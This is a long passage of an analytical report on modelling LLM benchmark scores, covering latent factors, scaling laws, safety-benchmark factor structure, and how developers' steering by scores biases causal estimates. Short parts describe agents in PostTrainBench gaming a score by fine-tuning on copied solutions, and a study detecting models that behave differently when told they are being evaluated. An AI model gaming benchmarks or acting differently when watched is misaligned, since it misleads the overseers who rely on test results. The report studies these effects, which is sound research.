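The slope of the general factor on size, 1.05, has a reliability of 0.97, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.2 across the fits. A similar though not identical measure for the raw scores was only 0.53. The strongest part of the paper's case for its method is that size has a stable relation to what the benchmarks share, which the raw scores obscure. Apart from its relation to the general factor, size matters mainly for the knowledge-heavy MMLU-Pro.

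The second row concerns models that the leaderboard lists as using a chat template, a fixed conversation format that usually accompanies instruction training. These models are 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and the reliability is 0.99. They are slightly lower on the general factor. In a model with one latent variable, the IFEval difference would be a direct effect, and an index that averaged the six benchmarks would count part of it as general capability. They are also 1.03 units lower on the factor for MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories. Hardy and colleagues suggest that instruction training may impair this kind of reasoning, but the reliability is only 0.47.

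The last row shows why the coefficients should not be read as causal effects. The coefficient for chat tuning, which here means training on human preferences and similar methods, is −1.05. This probably reflects differences between the tuned models and the others that the regression leaves out, such as their age and base models. If the coefficient were causal, it would mean that chat tuning reduces an AI model's general ability as much as a tenfold cut in size.

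Hardy and colleagues also ranked the models by estimated general ability. The new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the leaderboard, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But of the roughly 40 models in the top 1%, only one stayed in that group. The researchers attribute this to noise in the leaderboard. Some of the change may also come from the method, because an estimate from a latent regression, like one from any MIMIC model, depends on the causes (here size and tuning) as well as on the answers.

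### Size, training data and model families

Developers choose both a model's size and the number of tokens, or fragments of text, it is trained on. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) accounts for both. Its data cover 12 benchmarks from two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, with 168 models from 75 families in the first version and 216 models from 146 families in the second. A family is a set of related models of different sizes, such as Llama 3, and its instruction-tuned version counts as a separate family.

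In their model, each skill θ of an AI model is

θ = α + β₁ log(size) + β₂ log(tokens) + β₃ log(size) × log(tokens)

The term α is the same for every member of a family and represents the family's architecture, data quality and everything else that makes it efficient. It replaces the disturbance ζ in a MIMIC model. Two members of a family with the same size and number of training tokens therefore have exactly the same skills.

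Cai and colleagues chose four skills using the AIC. To give each a definite meaning, they picked four benchmarks and assumed that each depends on one skill only. The slopes differ considerably (standard errors are between 0.05 and 0.12):

| Skill | Benchmark that defines it | Slope on log size | Slope on log tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH | 0.432 | 0.774 |
| Instruction following | IFEval | 0.190 | 0.324 |
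| Common sense | HellaSwag | 0.840 | 0.384 |
| Logic and language | BIG-Bench Hard | 0.656 | 0.445 |

Instruction following depends least on either input. Hardy and colleagues likewise found no significant effect of size on the factor specific to IFEval. Cai and colleagues again found a clear gain in instruction following and little change in the other skills when they compared the Yi-1.5 family with its chat version.

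The estimates provably approach the true values as the number of families grows, assuming that the model is identified and that α is exogenous, meaning that it is drawn for each family independently of size and tokens. The exogeneity assumption may well be false. If recent developers have both better methods and more data, the slope on tokens will include some of the benefit of the better methods.

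Comparisons within a family would avoid this problem, since its members share the same α. But at least 76 of the 146 families on the second leaderboard had only one model, because there were too few models for more than 70 families to have two. For those 76 or more families, only the independence assumption separates the effect of the inputs from the quality of the family.

Cai and colleagues make two practical arguments for the model, which depend on this assumption to different degrees. The first is that it can predict benchmark scores. They withheld six models, including the largest versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2, and predicted their scores using smaller models from the same families. Nearly all the 95% intervals contained the actual score. Such predictions can be accurate even if the slopes are not causal, as long as developers keep choosing size and data as before.

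The second argument is that developers can use the slopes to divide a computing budget between model size and training data, which requires the slopes to be causal. For about 6.4 × 10²² operations, the model's recommended allocation is 0.7 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens for mathematics, but 71 billion parameters and 0.15 trillion tokens for common sense. Both allocations lie at the edge of the range of token counts that Cai and colleagues allowed, so they reflect the limits of the data more than an optimum.

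### Safety benchmarks and a single risk index

A regulator or company might want a single number for risk, as others want one for capability. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately, then applied factor analysis to the estimates for the 134 models with complete data.

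Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted very badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Three factors explained 77%. The CFI compares a model with one that has no correlations, and the usual standard is 0.95. Two factors reached 0.88 and three reached 0.97. Another analysis, based on individual questions, supported two factors. The researchers are confident only that there is more than one factor.

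They call the first factor refusal strictness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward AI models for refusing harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful, and its correlations with the other two are between −0.67 and −0.77. The second factor, truthfulness, is almost uncorrelated with the first (0.01). The third, contextual harm, correlates with refusal strictness at 0.65.

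These results make it hard to summarise risk in a single index. One latent variable can fit OR-Bench-Hard with a negative loading, but the variable then measures how readily an AI model refuses, not how safe it is, and it leaves out truthfulness. A plain average depends heavily on which benchmarks are included. Five of the eight reward refusal of harmful requests, and one penalises needless refusal. If training raised each of the five by one unit, lowered the one by one unit and left the other two unchanged, the average would rise by (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5, though the AI model might only have become more reluctant to answer anything.

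A risk index can still be built as a weighted sum, but choosing the weights requires judging how bad needless refusals are compared with harmful answers, which factor analysis cannot do. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting the abilities separately and giving reasons for any weights. All eight benchmarks test how AI models respond to prompts. A risk index would also need a measure of how much damage a model could do if it complied, which none of them provides.

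Their main case for item response theory does not require a single index. About ten questions, each chosen based on the earlier answers, were enough to estimate the score on several benchmarks, which cuts the cost by 97–99%. The method can also detect some models that behave differently when tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, sometimes for all questions and sometimes only for certain ones. Checking for both improbable answer patterns and a shift from the model's earlier ability detected 94–97% of these cases. They did not try these checks on models trained to evade detection.

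### No arrow from scores back to training

None of the models in this section includes an effect of benchmark scores on training. The factor analyses cannot include one because they contain no training inputs. In the three models with causes, every arrow runs either from inputs to abilities or from abilities to scores.

*AI Cartography* states in its first sentence that leaderboard scores drive AI development. Yet its formal argument for latent regression assumes that the errors in the scores average zero at every model size. That assumption would fail if the makers of large models also worked harder on the leaderboard's particular tests. The contributor effects can absorb a lasting difference between contributors, but not a change that a contributor makes after seeing a score.

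Kearns warns that companies may release only the AI models that do well in internal testing, and calls the structured capabilities model purely observational. The Open LLM Leaderboard offers some protection because submitters cannot withdraw a public result, but they can still look at it before they train the next model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues likewise note that safety scores influence release decisions, so the 192 models they could test had already passed through some such selection.

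The scaling law of Cai and colleagues omits a possible effect of early scores on model size and training tokens. A developer whose small models do unusually well may decide to train a much larger one on more data. Family quality would then be correlated with size and tokens, and the estimated slopes for these inputs would include some of the effect of family quality.

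## How benchmark scores steer training

Developers use benchmark scores to choose among versions of an AI model, select training data, allocate compute and decide what to release. Each of these decisions lets scores affect something that a MIMIC model takes as given. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 studies by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, describes benchmarks as a continuous influence on how developers train and fine-tune AI models. But the reviewers deliberately collected papers that criticise benchmarks, so the review does not show how strong that influence is.

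### A rule for steering

The simplest way to add steering to the model is a third equation:

x = w + d·s

Here x is an input such as log compute, s is the average benchmark score, and d is the strength of the developer's response to that score. The term w is the part of the input that the developer decides on other grounds, such as the budget or the supply of chips. If d is 0.5, a developer who sees an average score one unit higher will use half a unit more log compute. d is positive when a developer puts more resources into whatever looks promising, and negative when a developer responds to a weak result with extra training.

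It matters whose score s is. Within one AI model's development, the developer tests, adjusts the training and tests again, so input and score affect each other. In the example with four benchmarks and γ = 0.5, all loadings are 1, so the average score is s = γx + ζ + ε̄, where ε̄ is the average of the four errors. Substituting this into the steering rule and solving for x gives

x = (w + d(ζ + ε̄)) / (1 − dγ)

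provided that dγ is less than 1. With d = 0.5, this is x = 1.33w + 0.67(ζ + ε̄). An AI model with one more unit of unexplained capability ends up with 0.67 units more log compute, and so does an AI model that was merely one unit luckier on the tests. Exogeneity therefore fails for both ζ and ε, which biases the estimate of γ. (The formula assumes that the errors are the same at every round of testing. That is partly true if the developer keeps using the same questions.)

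When developers steer by the previous AI model's scores, the rule becomes xₜ = wₜ + d·sₜ₋₁, where t is the generation. Nothing done to the new model can change the old one's score, so the rule isn't circular. Exogeneity would still hold if the old model's ζ and errors were unrelated to the new one's. But developers carry over good methods from one generation to the next, along with habits that happen to score well with a particular grader. A high score in one generation therefore predicts both more compute and a higher ζ in the next.

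### Picking the best of several variants

Near the end of development, a company usually has several candidate models that differ in their fine-tuning or settings. If some are more capable than others, choosing by score raises ζ, because the company gets a better model for the same compute. But choosing by score also favours candidates whose errors happen to raise their scores.

Suppose ten variants are equally capable. Each benchmark in the example has an error variance of 0.8, so the average of four has an error variance of 0.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.45. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will overstate its variant's capability by an average of 1.54 × 0.45 = 0.69 units. To raise capability by that much, the developer would need almost 1.4 more units of log compute.

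The excess grows slowly with the number of variants, from 0.25 for two to 0.90 for 27 and 1.13 for a hundred. If every company picked the best of ten, all scores would rise by the same 0.69 and the ranking would not get worse. The ranking gets worse when some companies test more variants than others. The problem is greater when those companies also have the most compute, because x is then correlated with ε.

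In practice, variants differ in true capability. If their true capabilities also have a variance of 0.2, the highest-scoring of ten variants scores 0.97 above the average, and half of that lead reflects higher true capability.

#### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of this kind of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. By collecting random comparisons between January and March 2025, they found that some companies were testing unreleased variants of their models under false names. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the separate leaderboard for images. Google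 tested ten, and academic laboratories tested none.

Singh and colleagues also tried the practice themselves. They submitted two identical copies of one AI model, which received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Two different variants of a larger model, both finalists in the company's own tests, received 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. They simulated larger numbers of variants, but the paper reports the result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

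LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that any provider may test as many variants as capacity allows, that the rules have been public since March 2024, and that the ratings of the two identical copies have overlapping margins of error. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation draws scores from a normal distribution whose variance Singh and colleagues chose, and that it mixes real differences between variants with noise. The note also argues that helping a company find its best variant is part of a benchmark's job. In LMArena's own simulation, which starts from real votes, the best of 50 identical variants was overrated by only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and this excess disappears as new votes come in.

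Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since many of the paper's authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. LMArena is probably closer to the truth about the size of the noise. The ratings of the identical copies had margins of about 21 points either way. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical variants would be rated roughly 21 points too high. Four times as many votes would halve that error.

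But new votes remove only the effect of chance on a rating, so a model can keep a lasting advantage specific to one benchmark, such as a chatty style that Arena voters like. A company that picks the variant with the highest rating selects for this advantage as well as for capability. LMArena's claim that any sizeable gain must reflect a substantially better model is therefore too strong, unless "better" means better liked by its voters.

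#### A different variant for each benchmark

Choosing a different top-scoring model for each benchmark makes the bias worse. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the company had done this for Llama 4. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him as saying "results were fudged a little bit". He had played almost no part in Meta's language models for years, so his account may be second-hand.

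In the example, the error on one benchmark has a standard deviation of 0.89, twice that of the error on the average. If a company tests ten equally capable variants and reports the highest score on each benchmark, every reported score will be about 1.38 too high, and so will their average. This bias is twice as large as it would be if the company chose one variant by its average score. The reported scores also don't describe any actual AI model, though a factor analysis would treat them as one model's scores.

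### Choosing data and training tasks

Scores can also influence what data an AI model is trained on. This changes x if x includes the training data, and it may add a direct effect on the benchmark that the data resemble.

In Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, the OpenAI co-founder describes how benchmark scores steer training. In pretraining, developers used all the text they could get, so they had little to decide. Reinforcement learning, in which an AI model attempts tasks and learns from graded results, requires someone to choose the tasks. Sutskever says that people want good scores at release and ask what training would help, often without meaning to train for the test. This would explain why AI models do better on benchmarks than in use. His account is informed opinion, and he introduces the part about other companies with "From what I hear".

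Logan Kilpatrick of Google similarly warns in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* that companies that keep trying to raise their benchmark scores "end up just optimizing for those benchmarks", and says the true test is whether people find the AI model useful. If Google acts on this view, some of its training decisions respond to user behaviour, which belongs in w as long as it is unrelated to the scores.

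Singh and colleagues measured how much such data can help by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures that contained 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, its win rates against a fixed opponent were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% respectively, while its score on MMLU barely moved. LMArena objects that the result does not carry over to human votes because a language model grades Arena-Hard. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but the experiment still shows that a developer can easily raise one score while barely changing another. Companies also differ in their access to the data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, and 83 open-weight models together received less than a third.

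AI agents can now make these choices themselves. In PostTrainBench, an agent has ten hours and one graphics processor to raise a small AI model's score on a given task. *What does your benchmark actually measure?* (shash42, 2026) reports that the two best agents mostly fine-tuned the small model on stronger models' worked solutions, which were often available online. This raises scores but doesn't help a developer whose model is already the strongest. The post concludes that a benchmark under optimization pressure measures the simplest way to raise its score.

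#### Contamination without steering

The test itself may also be in an AI model's training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, added copies of a mathematics test to the pretraining data of small language models, and performance improved with the number of copies. But contamination can happen without steering. If a web crawl happens to include the answers, they directly affect the score even though nobody responded to an earlier score, so d could still be zero.

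The distinction matters for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that most leading developers used to report. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gave two reasons for dropping it. One was faulty tests. OpenAI had software engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and 59.4% of them had serious flaws, such as tests that require a function name the task never mentions. These flawed tasks make up 16% of the whole benchmark, and the true share could be higher because the engineers reviewed only hard tasks.

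The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three AI models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. Because the tasks come from popular open-source projects, developers could have exposed their models to them unintentionally. The audit did not estimate how many points this exposure added to scores.

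OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. The best pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026 after finding that about 30% of these tasks were broken too, as The Stack reported in *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The rapid rise could mean that developers were steering by the benchmark, but it could also mean that their AI models had simply become much better at programming.

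### Moving compute towards what scored well

A developer can also use scores to decide which projects get more compute. This is the simplest form of the steering rule, with log compute as x. The scores usually come from an earlier model or from small trial versions of a large one, because the developer has to commit the compute for a large training run before it can test the result.

There is little public evidence for this route. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that flawed benchmarks can affect research priorities, which implies that scores influence those priorities. It does not report how much compute has been allocated in response to scores.

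A theoretical argument suggests that compute is often not the input that responds most. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, model a laboratory that chooses how much effort to put into activities such as pretraining and fine-tuning. The laboratory wants a high total score, dislikes risk and pays a cost that rises with the square of its effort. With one activity and one benchmark, its best choice is

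effort = (weight of the benchmark × points gained per unit of effort) / cost

where "cost" is the constant that sets how steeply costs rise. If the benchmark's weight in the total doubles, so does the effort. If the activity becomes twice as expensive, the effort halves.

Haupt and colleagues compared the costs of pretraining, fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning, using a family of 4-billion-parameter AI models whose versions differ in how much of each they received. Fine-tuning was the cheapest way to improve the answer for about half of the benchmark questions, reinforcement learning for a third and pretraining for only 14%. The pretraining estimates rest on three versions, and costs at a leading laboratory may be quite different. If the pattern does hold there, looking for steering only in total compute will miss much of it.

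Unlike the laboratory in the steering rule, the one in this theory responds to what a benchmark rewards without needing to see a score first. Two companies that train for a popular benchmark from the start could therefore have a d of zero, because lucky scores would not affect their inputs. Their training could still directly affect their scores on that benchmark.

Taking a test does not change an AI model's parameters. A person, or an automated process that someone set up, has to use the result in training. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that AI models adapt to evaluations while taking them, without human intervention, which is wrong as a general description. Its argument that whole development pipelines revolve around standard tests is more convincing.

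### Deciding what to release

The last decision is whether to release the AI model, which does not change the model itself. OpenAI says that benchmark results inform its deployment and safety decisions. LMArena publishes ratings only for publicly available AI models, so a variant withheld after doing badly in private testing gets no published rating.

Release decisions therefore affect which AI models are in the data. Suppose that developers set compute without regard to scores, so exogeneity holds for all the AI models they train, but they release only those with above-average scores. Among the released AI models, those with little compute will then tend to have better methods or better luck than those with a lot. In the example, with normally distributed disturbances, the correlation between log compute and ζ is zero among all AI models and about −0.32 among the released ones. If an analyst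 has only the released AI models, exogeneity fails in the analyst's data even though d is zero.

Some developers are trying to keep certain scores out of these decisions. Google DeepMind (2026) uses evaluations throughout development, but in August it announced a test of a Gemini model on confidential benchmarks, run with outside partners inside a cryptographic "box". This setup is meant to stop anyone from using those benchmarks to improve later results. The precaution makes sense only if Google DeepMind thinks ordinary benchmarks are used this way.

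### When rankings survive a new test

A benchmark can still rank models well after years of steering their training. The best-known evidence comes from image recognition, where researchers had tuned their models on the same few test sets for about a decade. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs for one of these benchmarks, ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test, but the ranking of models hardly changed, and gains on the old test came with slightly larger gains on the new one. If progress had come mainly from selecting models that happened to score well on the old test, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy.

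Data-science competitions on Kaggle allow a similar check, because contestants see their scores on a public test set while a private one decides the winner. In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared scores on the two sets in 120 competitions and found little overfitting in most of them. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues tested language models on private school mathematics problems written to match a popular public set. Some model families scored several points lower on the private problems, but the leading models did about equally well on both.

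These results are a good reason not to dismiss every high score as luck or narrow training. They may not apply to current practice, because developers can now generate thousands of training tasks in the style of a benchmark, which image researchers in the 2010s could not do. They also don't show whether scores influence inputs. If a developer responds to a good score with more compute, and the compute makes the AI model more capable, the gain will also appear on a new test. The ranking would then be the same on both tests, however large d was.

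### The unknown size of d

Outsiders do not know how large d is at the leading laboratories. Singh and colleagues counted variants, but they could not see the private scores or how much weight Meta and Google gave them. Haupt and colleagues derive the form of a laboratory's response but do not estimate its strength. The statements from OpenAI and Google show that scores enter into decisions, but not what the companies would have done if the scores had been different.

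Public data on compute and scores are not enough to estimate d either, because they can look the same whether compute raises capability or promising AI models get more compute. A researcher would need the laboratory's own records of which scores it had when it made each decision and what it then changed. Many of those scores would come from internal tests that never appear on a leaderboard.

Even the sign of d is uncertain, and it may differ between companies. Suppose that half of them give a model more compute when its scores are good (d = 0.5) and the other half give it more to repair bad scores (d = −0.5), in both cases while that model is still being developed. The average d is then zero, but by the formula above, one unit of luck raises log compute by 0.67 in the first group and lowers it by 0.40 in the second, for an average increase of about 0.13.

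## Exogeneity: how feedback biases causal coefficients without spoiling the fit

Steering makes an AI model's compute depend on its unexplained capability (ζ) and its luck on the tests (ε), so exogeneity fails and a MIMIC model gives the wrong value for γ, the effect of compute. The data often still fit the MIMIC model perfectly, and in those cases checking the fit does not reveal the error.

Only one set of MIMIC parameters matches the population data, and its γ is the effect of compute only if exogeneity holds. Whenever compute is correlated with ζ, another MIMIC model, with exogenous compute and a different γ, implies exactly the same data as the true model. An analyst will find this second model, and no test of fit can distinguish it from the true one. Only the second model's existence needs a proof.

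### An exact fit with the wrong coefficient

Suppose the causes x are correlated with ζ but not with ε, and every other assumption holds. This could happen if a laboratory steers training with private tests whose errors are unrelated to those of the public benchmarks.

Now imagine regressing ζ on x. Nobody can run this regression, because ζ is unobserved, but its coefficients exist in the population. They split ζ into a part that goes along with the causes and a remainder ζ*:

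ζ = b'x + ζ*, where b = var(x)⁻¹cov(x, ζ)

With a single cause, b is just the covariance divided by the variance. Substituting this into the capability equation gives

η = (γ + b)'x + ζ*

The score equation, y = λη + ε, stays as it was. The remainder ζ* is uncorrelated with x, as the remainder of any regression is. It is also uncorrelated with ε, because neither ζ nor x is correlated with ε. So the rewritten equations satisfy all the assumptions of a MIMIC model, including exogeneity. The loadings and error variances are the true ones, but the causal coefficients are

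γ* = γ + var(x)⁻¹cov(x, ζ)

and the variance of ζ* is smaller than that of ζ. Even the latent variable is the same. Only the account of where capability comes from has changed.

The test that Ledolter and Abraham derived checks whether the slopes are proportional and whether the residuals have a one-factor pattern. Both conditions hold here, so with four benchmarks and one cause, the test statistic averages about 5 in large samples whether or not exogeneity holds. Checking whether compute is correlated with the residuals doesn't help either. Antonakis, Bendahan and colleagues (2010) point out in *On Making Causal Claims* that residuals are uncorrelated with the explanatory variables whether or not the underlying disturbance is. The estimation method adjusts the slope to remove any such correlation.

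In *Eight Myths About Causality and Structural Equation Models*, Bollen and Pearl (2012) class a zero covariance between disturbances as a strong causal assumption that researchers have to justify from outside knowledge. They add that passing a test of the model does not prove such assumptions but "lends credibility to them". That is reasonable for assumptions the test could have contradicted, but a good fit lends no credibility to exogeneity in a MIMIC model, because the model would fit equally well if exogeneity were false.

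With several causes, the bias can spread to the coefficients of exogenous ones. Suppose compute and data quality each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.6, and only compute is correlated with ζ, with covariance 0.3. The formula overstates compute's coefficient by 0.47 and understates data quality's by 0.28. An analyst would wrongly advise spending less on data, even though nobody chose the data in response to a score.

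### Steering by the average score

The proof assumed that compute is unrelated to the benchmark errors. A developer who uses the public benchmarks themselves to steer training also violates this assumption, but the model can still fit the data perfectly.

The following example is an invented illustration, and none of its numbers is an estimate for a real laboratory. It uses the four benchmarks from before, with loadings of 1, γ = 0.5, and a variance of 0.8 for ζ and for each error. Developers adjust compute during development by the steering rule x = w + 0.5s, where s is the average score and w, the part of log compute that they decide on other grounds, has a variance of 1. With these values, the earlier formula for x becomes

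x = (4/3)w + (2/3)(ζ + ε̄)

The average error ε̄ has a variance of 0.2, so ζ + ε̄ has a variance of 1 and x has a variance of 16/9 + 4/9 = 20/9, or about 2.22. The covariance of x with ζ is 2/3 × 0.8 = 0.533. Each benchmark's error has a weight of one quarter in the average error, so its covariance with x is 2/3 × 0.2 = 0.133.

The slope of every benchmark on log compute is then

0.5 + (0.533 + 0.133)/2.22 = 0.8

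Compute also absorbs some of the variation that belongs to ζ and ε. The amount is 0.667²/2.22 = 0.2 for each variance and each covariance, so the residual covariances fall from 0.8 to 0.6 and the residual variances from 1.6 to 1.4. An analyst who fits the MIMIC model gets these results:

| Parameter | True value | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| Each loading | 1 | 1 |
| Each error variance | 0.8 | 0.8 |
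| Causal coefficient γ | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Variance of ζ | 0.8 | 0.6 |

All five restrictions hold exactly. The four slopes are equal, the six residual covariances are equal, and both imply equal loadings. The measurement half of the model is correct. But a laboratory that used the fitted coefficient to plan a one-unit increase in capability would budget for 1.25 more units of log compute, when it needs 2.

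The excess of 0.3 has two sources. Developers gave more compute to AI models that were better anyway, which adds 0.533/2.22 = 0.24. They also gave more to AI models that were lucky in the tests, which adds the other 0.06. The coefficient still predicts correctly that two AI models differing by one unit of log compute will differ in score by 0.8 on average, as long as developers keep steering in the same way. Antonakis and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that a coefficient estimated in such conditions has no meaning, even as an association. However, 0.8 overstates the gain from buying more compute.

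### Why the average leaves no trace

The developers in the example respond only to the average of the four scores, so whether an AI model did better on the first benchmark than on the third has no influence on its compute. An analyst would need these differences between benchmarks to detect the steering. A MIMIC model with equal loadings implies that compute should not predict them, and this holds in the example despite the steering.

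The result also holds when the benchmarks are not equal. The covariance between the error in the optimal factor score and the error on one benchmark is proportional to that benchmark's weight times its error variance. Since the weight is proportional to the loading divided by the error variance, the covariance is proportional to the loading. So if developers steer by the optimal factor score, each benchmark's error is correlated with compute in proportion to its loading, which makes the effect of luck indistinguishable from that of capability. In the example, the optimal factor score is the plain average.

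Real benchmarks differ, and developers don't calculate optimal weights before each decision. This produces some misfit, but it can be very small. If the error variances were 0.4, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.2 and developers still used the plain average, the slopes would be 0.77, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.83. Even an analyst who knew that the loadings were equal would need about 800 independent AI models for the difference between the largest and smallest slopes to reach twice its standard error.

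Steering by one benchmark alone does spoil the fit. With x = w + 0.5y₁, the first benchmark has a slope of 0.93 on log compute, and the other three have slopes of 0.71. These slopes imply that the first loading is 1.3 times the others. But the first benchmark's residual has a covariance of 0.57 with each of the other residuals, which have a covariance of 0.69 with one another. These covariances imply that the first loading is only 0.83 times the others. No single set of loadings can match both the slopes and the covariances, so the test will reject the model in a large enough sample.

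Four of the five restrictions still hold. To repair the model, an analyst might allow a direct effect of compute on the first benchmark, as Stata did for income in its example of social status. The new model fits perfectly, but its causal coefficient of 0.71 is still too high, and it adds a false direct effect of 0.33 when the true one is zero. The analyst would conclude that extra compute improves a narrow skill that only the first benchmark tests, when developers actually gave more compute to AI models that did well on that benchmark.

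### One set of data, many explanations

When two variables affect each other, economists call this simultaneity. The standard example is a market in which the price influences the quantity that farmers sell and the quantity influences the price. A plot of prices against quantities then shows a mixture of the demand and supply curves rather than either one alone.

The slope of scores on compute is a mixture of the same kind. If v is the combined variance of ζ and ε̄, which is 1 in the example, then

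γ* = (γ × var w + d × v) / (var w + d² × v)

This is a weighted average of γ, which is how much scores respond to compute, and 1/d, which is the slope that the steering rule alone would produce. Under that rule, if developers add half a unit of compute for every extra point, AI models that differ by one unit of compute differ by two points. In the example, the weights are 0.8 on γ and 0.2 on 1/d, so the result is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8.

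Nothing in the data fixes the mixture. These three accounts imply identical variances and covariances for compute and all four benchmarks:

| Parameter | No steering | The example | No effect of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of compute, γ | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Strength of steering, d | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Variance of w | 2.22 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Variance of ζ | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.02 |
| Each error variance | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

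Infinitely many others lie in between. An analyst who assumes there is no steering, so that d is zero, can prove that the first column is the only solution under that assumption. If d must also be estimated, the data contain one number too few to determine the parameters. Srakar, Vecco and colleagues (2020) state in *MIMIC modelling with instrumental variables* that, in general, reverse causality between causes and indicators violates the assumptions of the MIMIC model and leaves it unidentified.

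Econometricians noticed the problem early. Two years after Jöreskog and Goldberger's paper on the MIMIC model, Robinson and Ferrara (1977), in *The estimation of a model for an unobservable variable with endogenous causes*, dropped the assumption that the causes are exogenous. Their chapter appeared in a volume that Goldberger co-edited. AI researchers who fit latent variables to leaderboards face the same problem.

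### A small error in the index

A wrong γ matters less for the capability estimates of individual AI models. With the true parameters, the best estimate is still 0.8s + 0.1x, because steering affects compute only through a score the analyst already knows. With the fitted parameters, it is 0.75s + 0.2x. For a given average score, one more unit of log compute therefore raises the estimate by 0.2 instead of the correct 0.1.

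This can reverse a ranking. Suppose one AI model has an average score 0.4 lower than another's but used two more units of log compute. Its estimated capability is 0.12 lower than the other's with the correct formula, but 0.10 higher with the fitted one. The error favors developers with large computing budgets over efficient ones.

Over all AI models, though, the loss of accuracy is slight. The average squared error of the capability estimate rises from 0.16 to 0.17, compared with 0.20 for the average score alone. An analyst who calculated the error from the fitted model would expect 0.15 and be somewhat overconfident. So the same fitted model can overstate the effect of compute by 60% and still estimate capability almost as well as possible. An index that uses only scores, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, does not contain γ and so avoids this particular error.

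### More benchmarks

A natural response is to add benchmarks until the measurement error averages out. In the example, this removes only the part of the bias that comes from luck. With sixteen benchmarks, γ* is 0.76. With unlimited benchmarks, ε̄ disappears, the average score equals capability, and γ* is

(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.25 × 0.8) = 0.9/1.2 = 0.75

Developers who could observe capability perfectly would still give more compute to AI models with a high ζ. Most of the bias arises because the scores are informative. If the scores were pure noise, using them to allocate compute would not favor good AI models.

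### Using only earlier scores

Another objection is that a score cannot affect compute that a developer has already used, so perhaps only the previous AI model's scores matter. The economist Henry Schultz used a similar idea for farm prices. If farmers decide how much to plant after seeing last year's price, there is no circularity because this year's crop cannot change that price.

With the rule xₜ = wₜ + 0.5sₜ₋₁, if nothing unmeasured carries over from one generation to the next, the bias disappears and the fitted coefficient is 0.5.

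But suppose that ζ persists, with a correlation of 0.8 between successive generations, while the test errors and w are new each time. Let C be the covariance of compute with ζ in the same generation. Compute responds to the old score with a coefficient of 0.5, the old score contains the old ζ both directly and through the old compute, and a share of 0.8 of the old ζ carries over. Therefore

C = 0.5 × 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.5C)

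which gives C = 0.4. The variance of compute settles at 1.44, so γ* = 0.5 + 0.4/1.44 = 0.78. This is almost as high as with steering during development. Since x is now correlated with ζ but not with ε, the proof above applies directly, and the fit is again exact. If the benchmark errors persist with the same correlation of 0.8, perhaps because a company's AI models keep the same answering style, γ* rises to 0.84.

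Bellemare, Masaki and Pepinsky (2017), in *Lagged Explanatory Variables and the Estimation of Causal Effect*, analysed the same reasoning in political science, where researchers often replace an explanatory variable with its value from the year before. They counted 77 articles from 2014 that used this method in the field's leading journals. Of these, 54 either used it to avoid reverse causality and similar problems or gave no reason. They show that the substitution only moves the problem back one period, unless there are "no dynamics among unobservables". Researchers cannot test that assumption directly because it concerns variables they do not observe.

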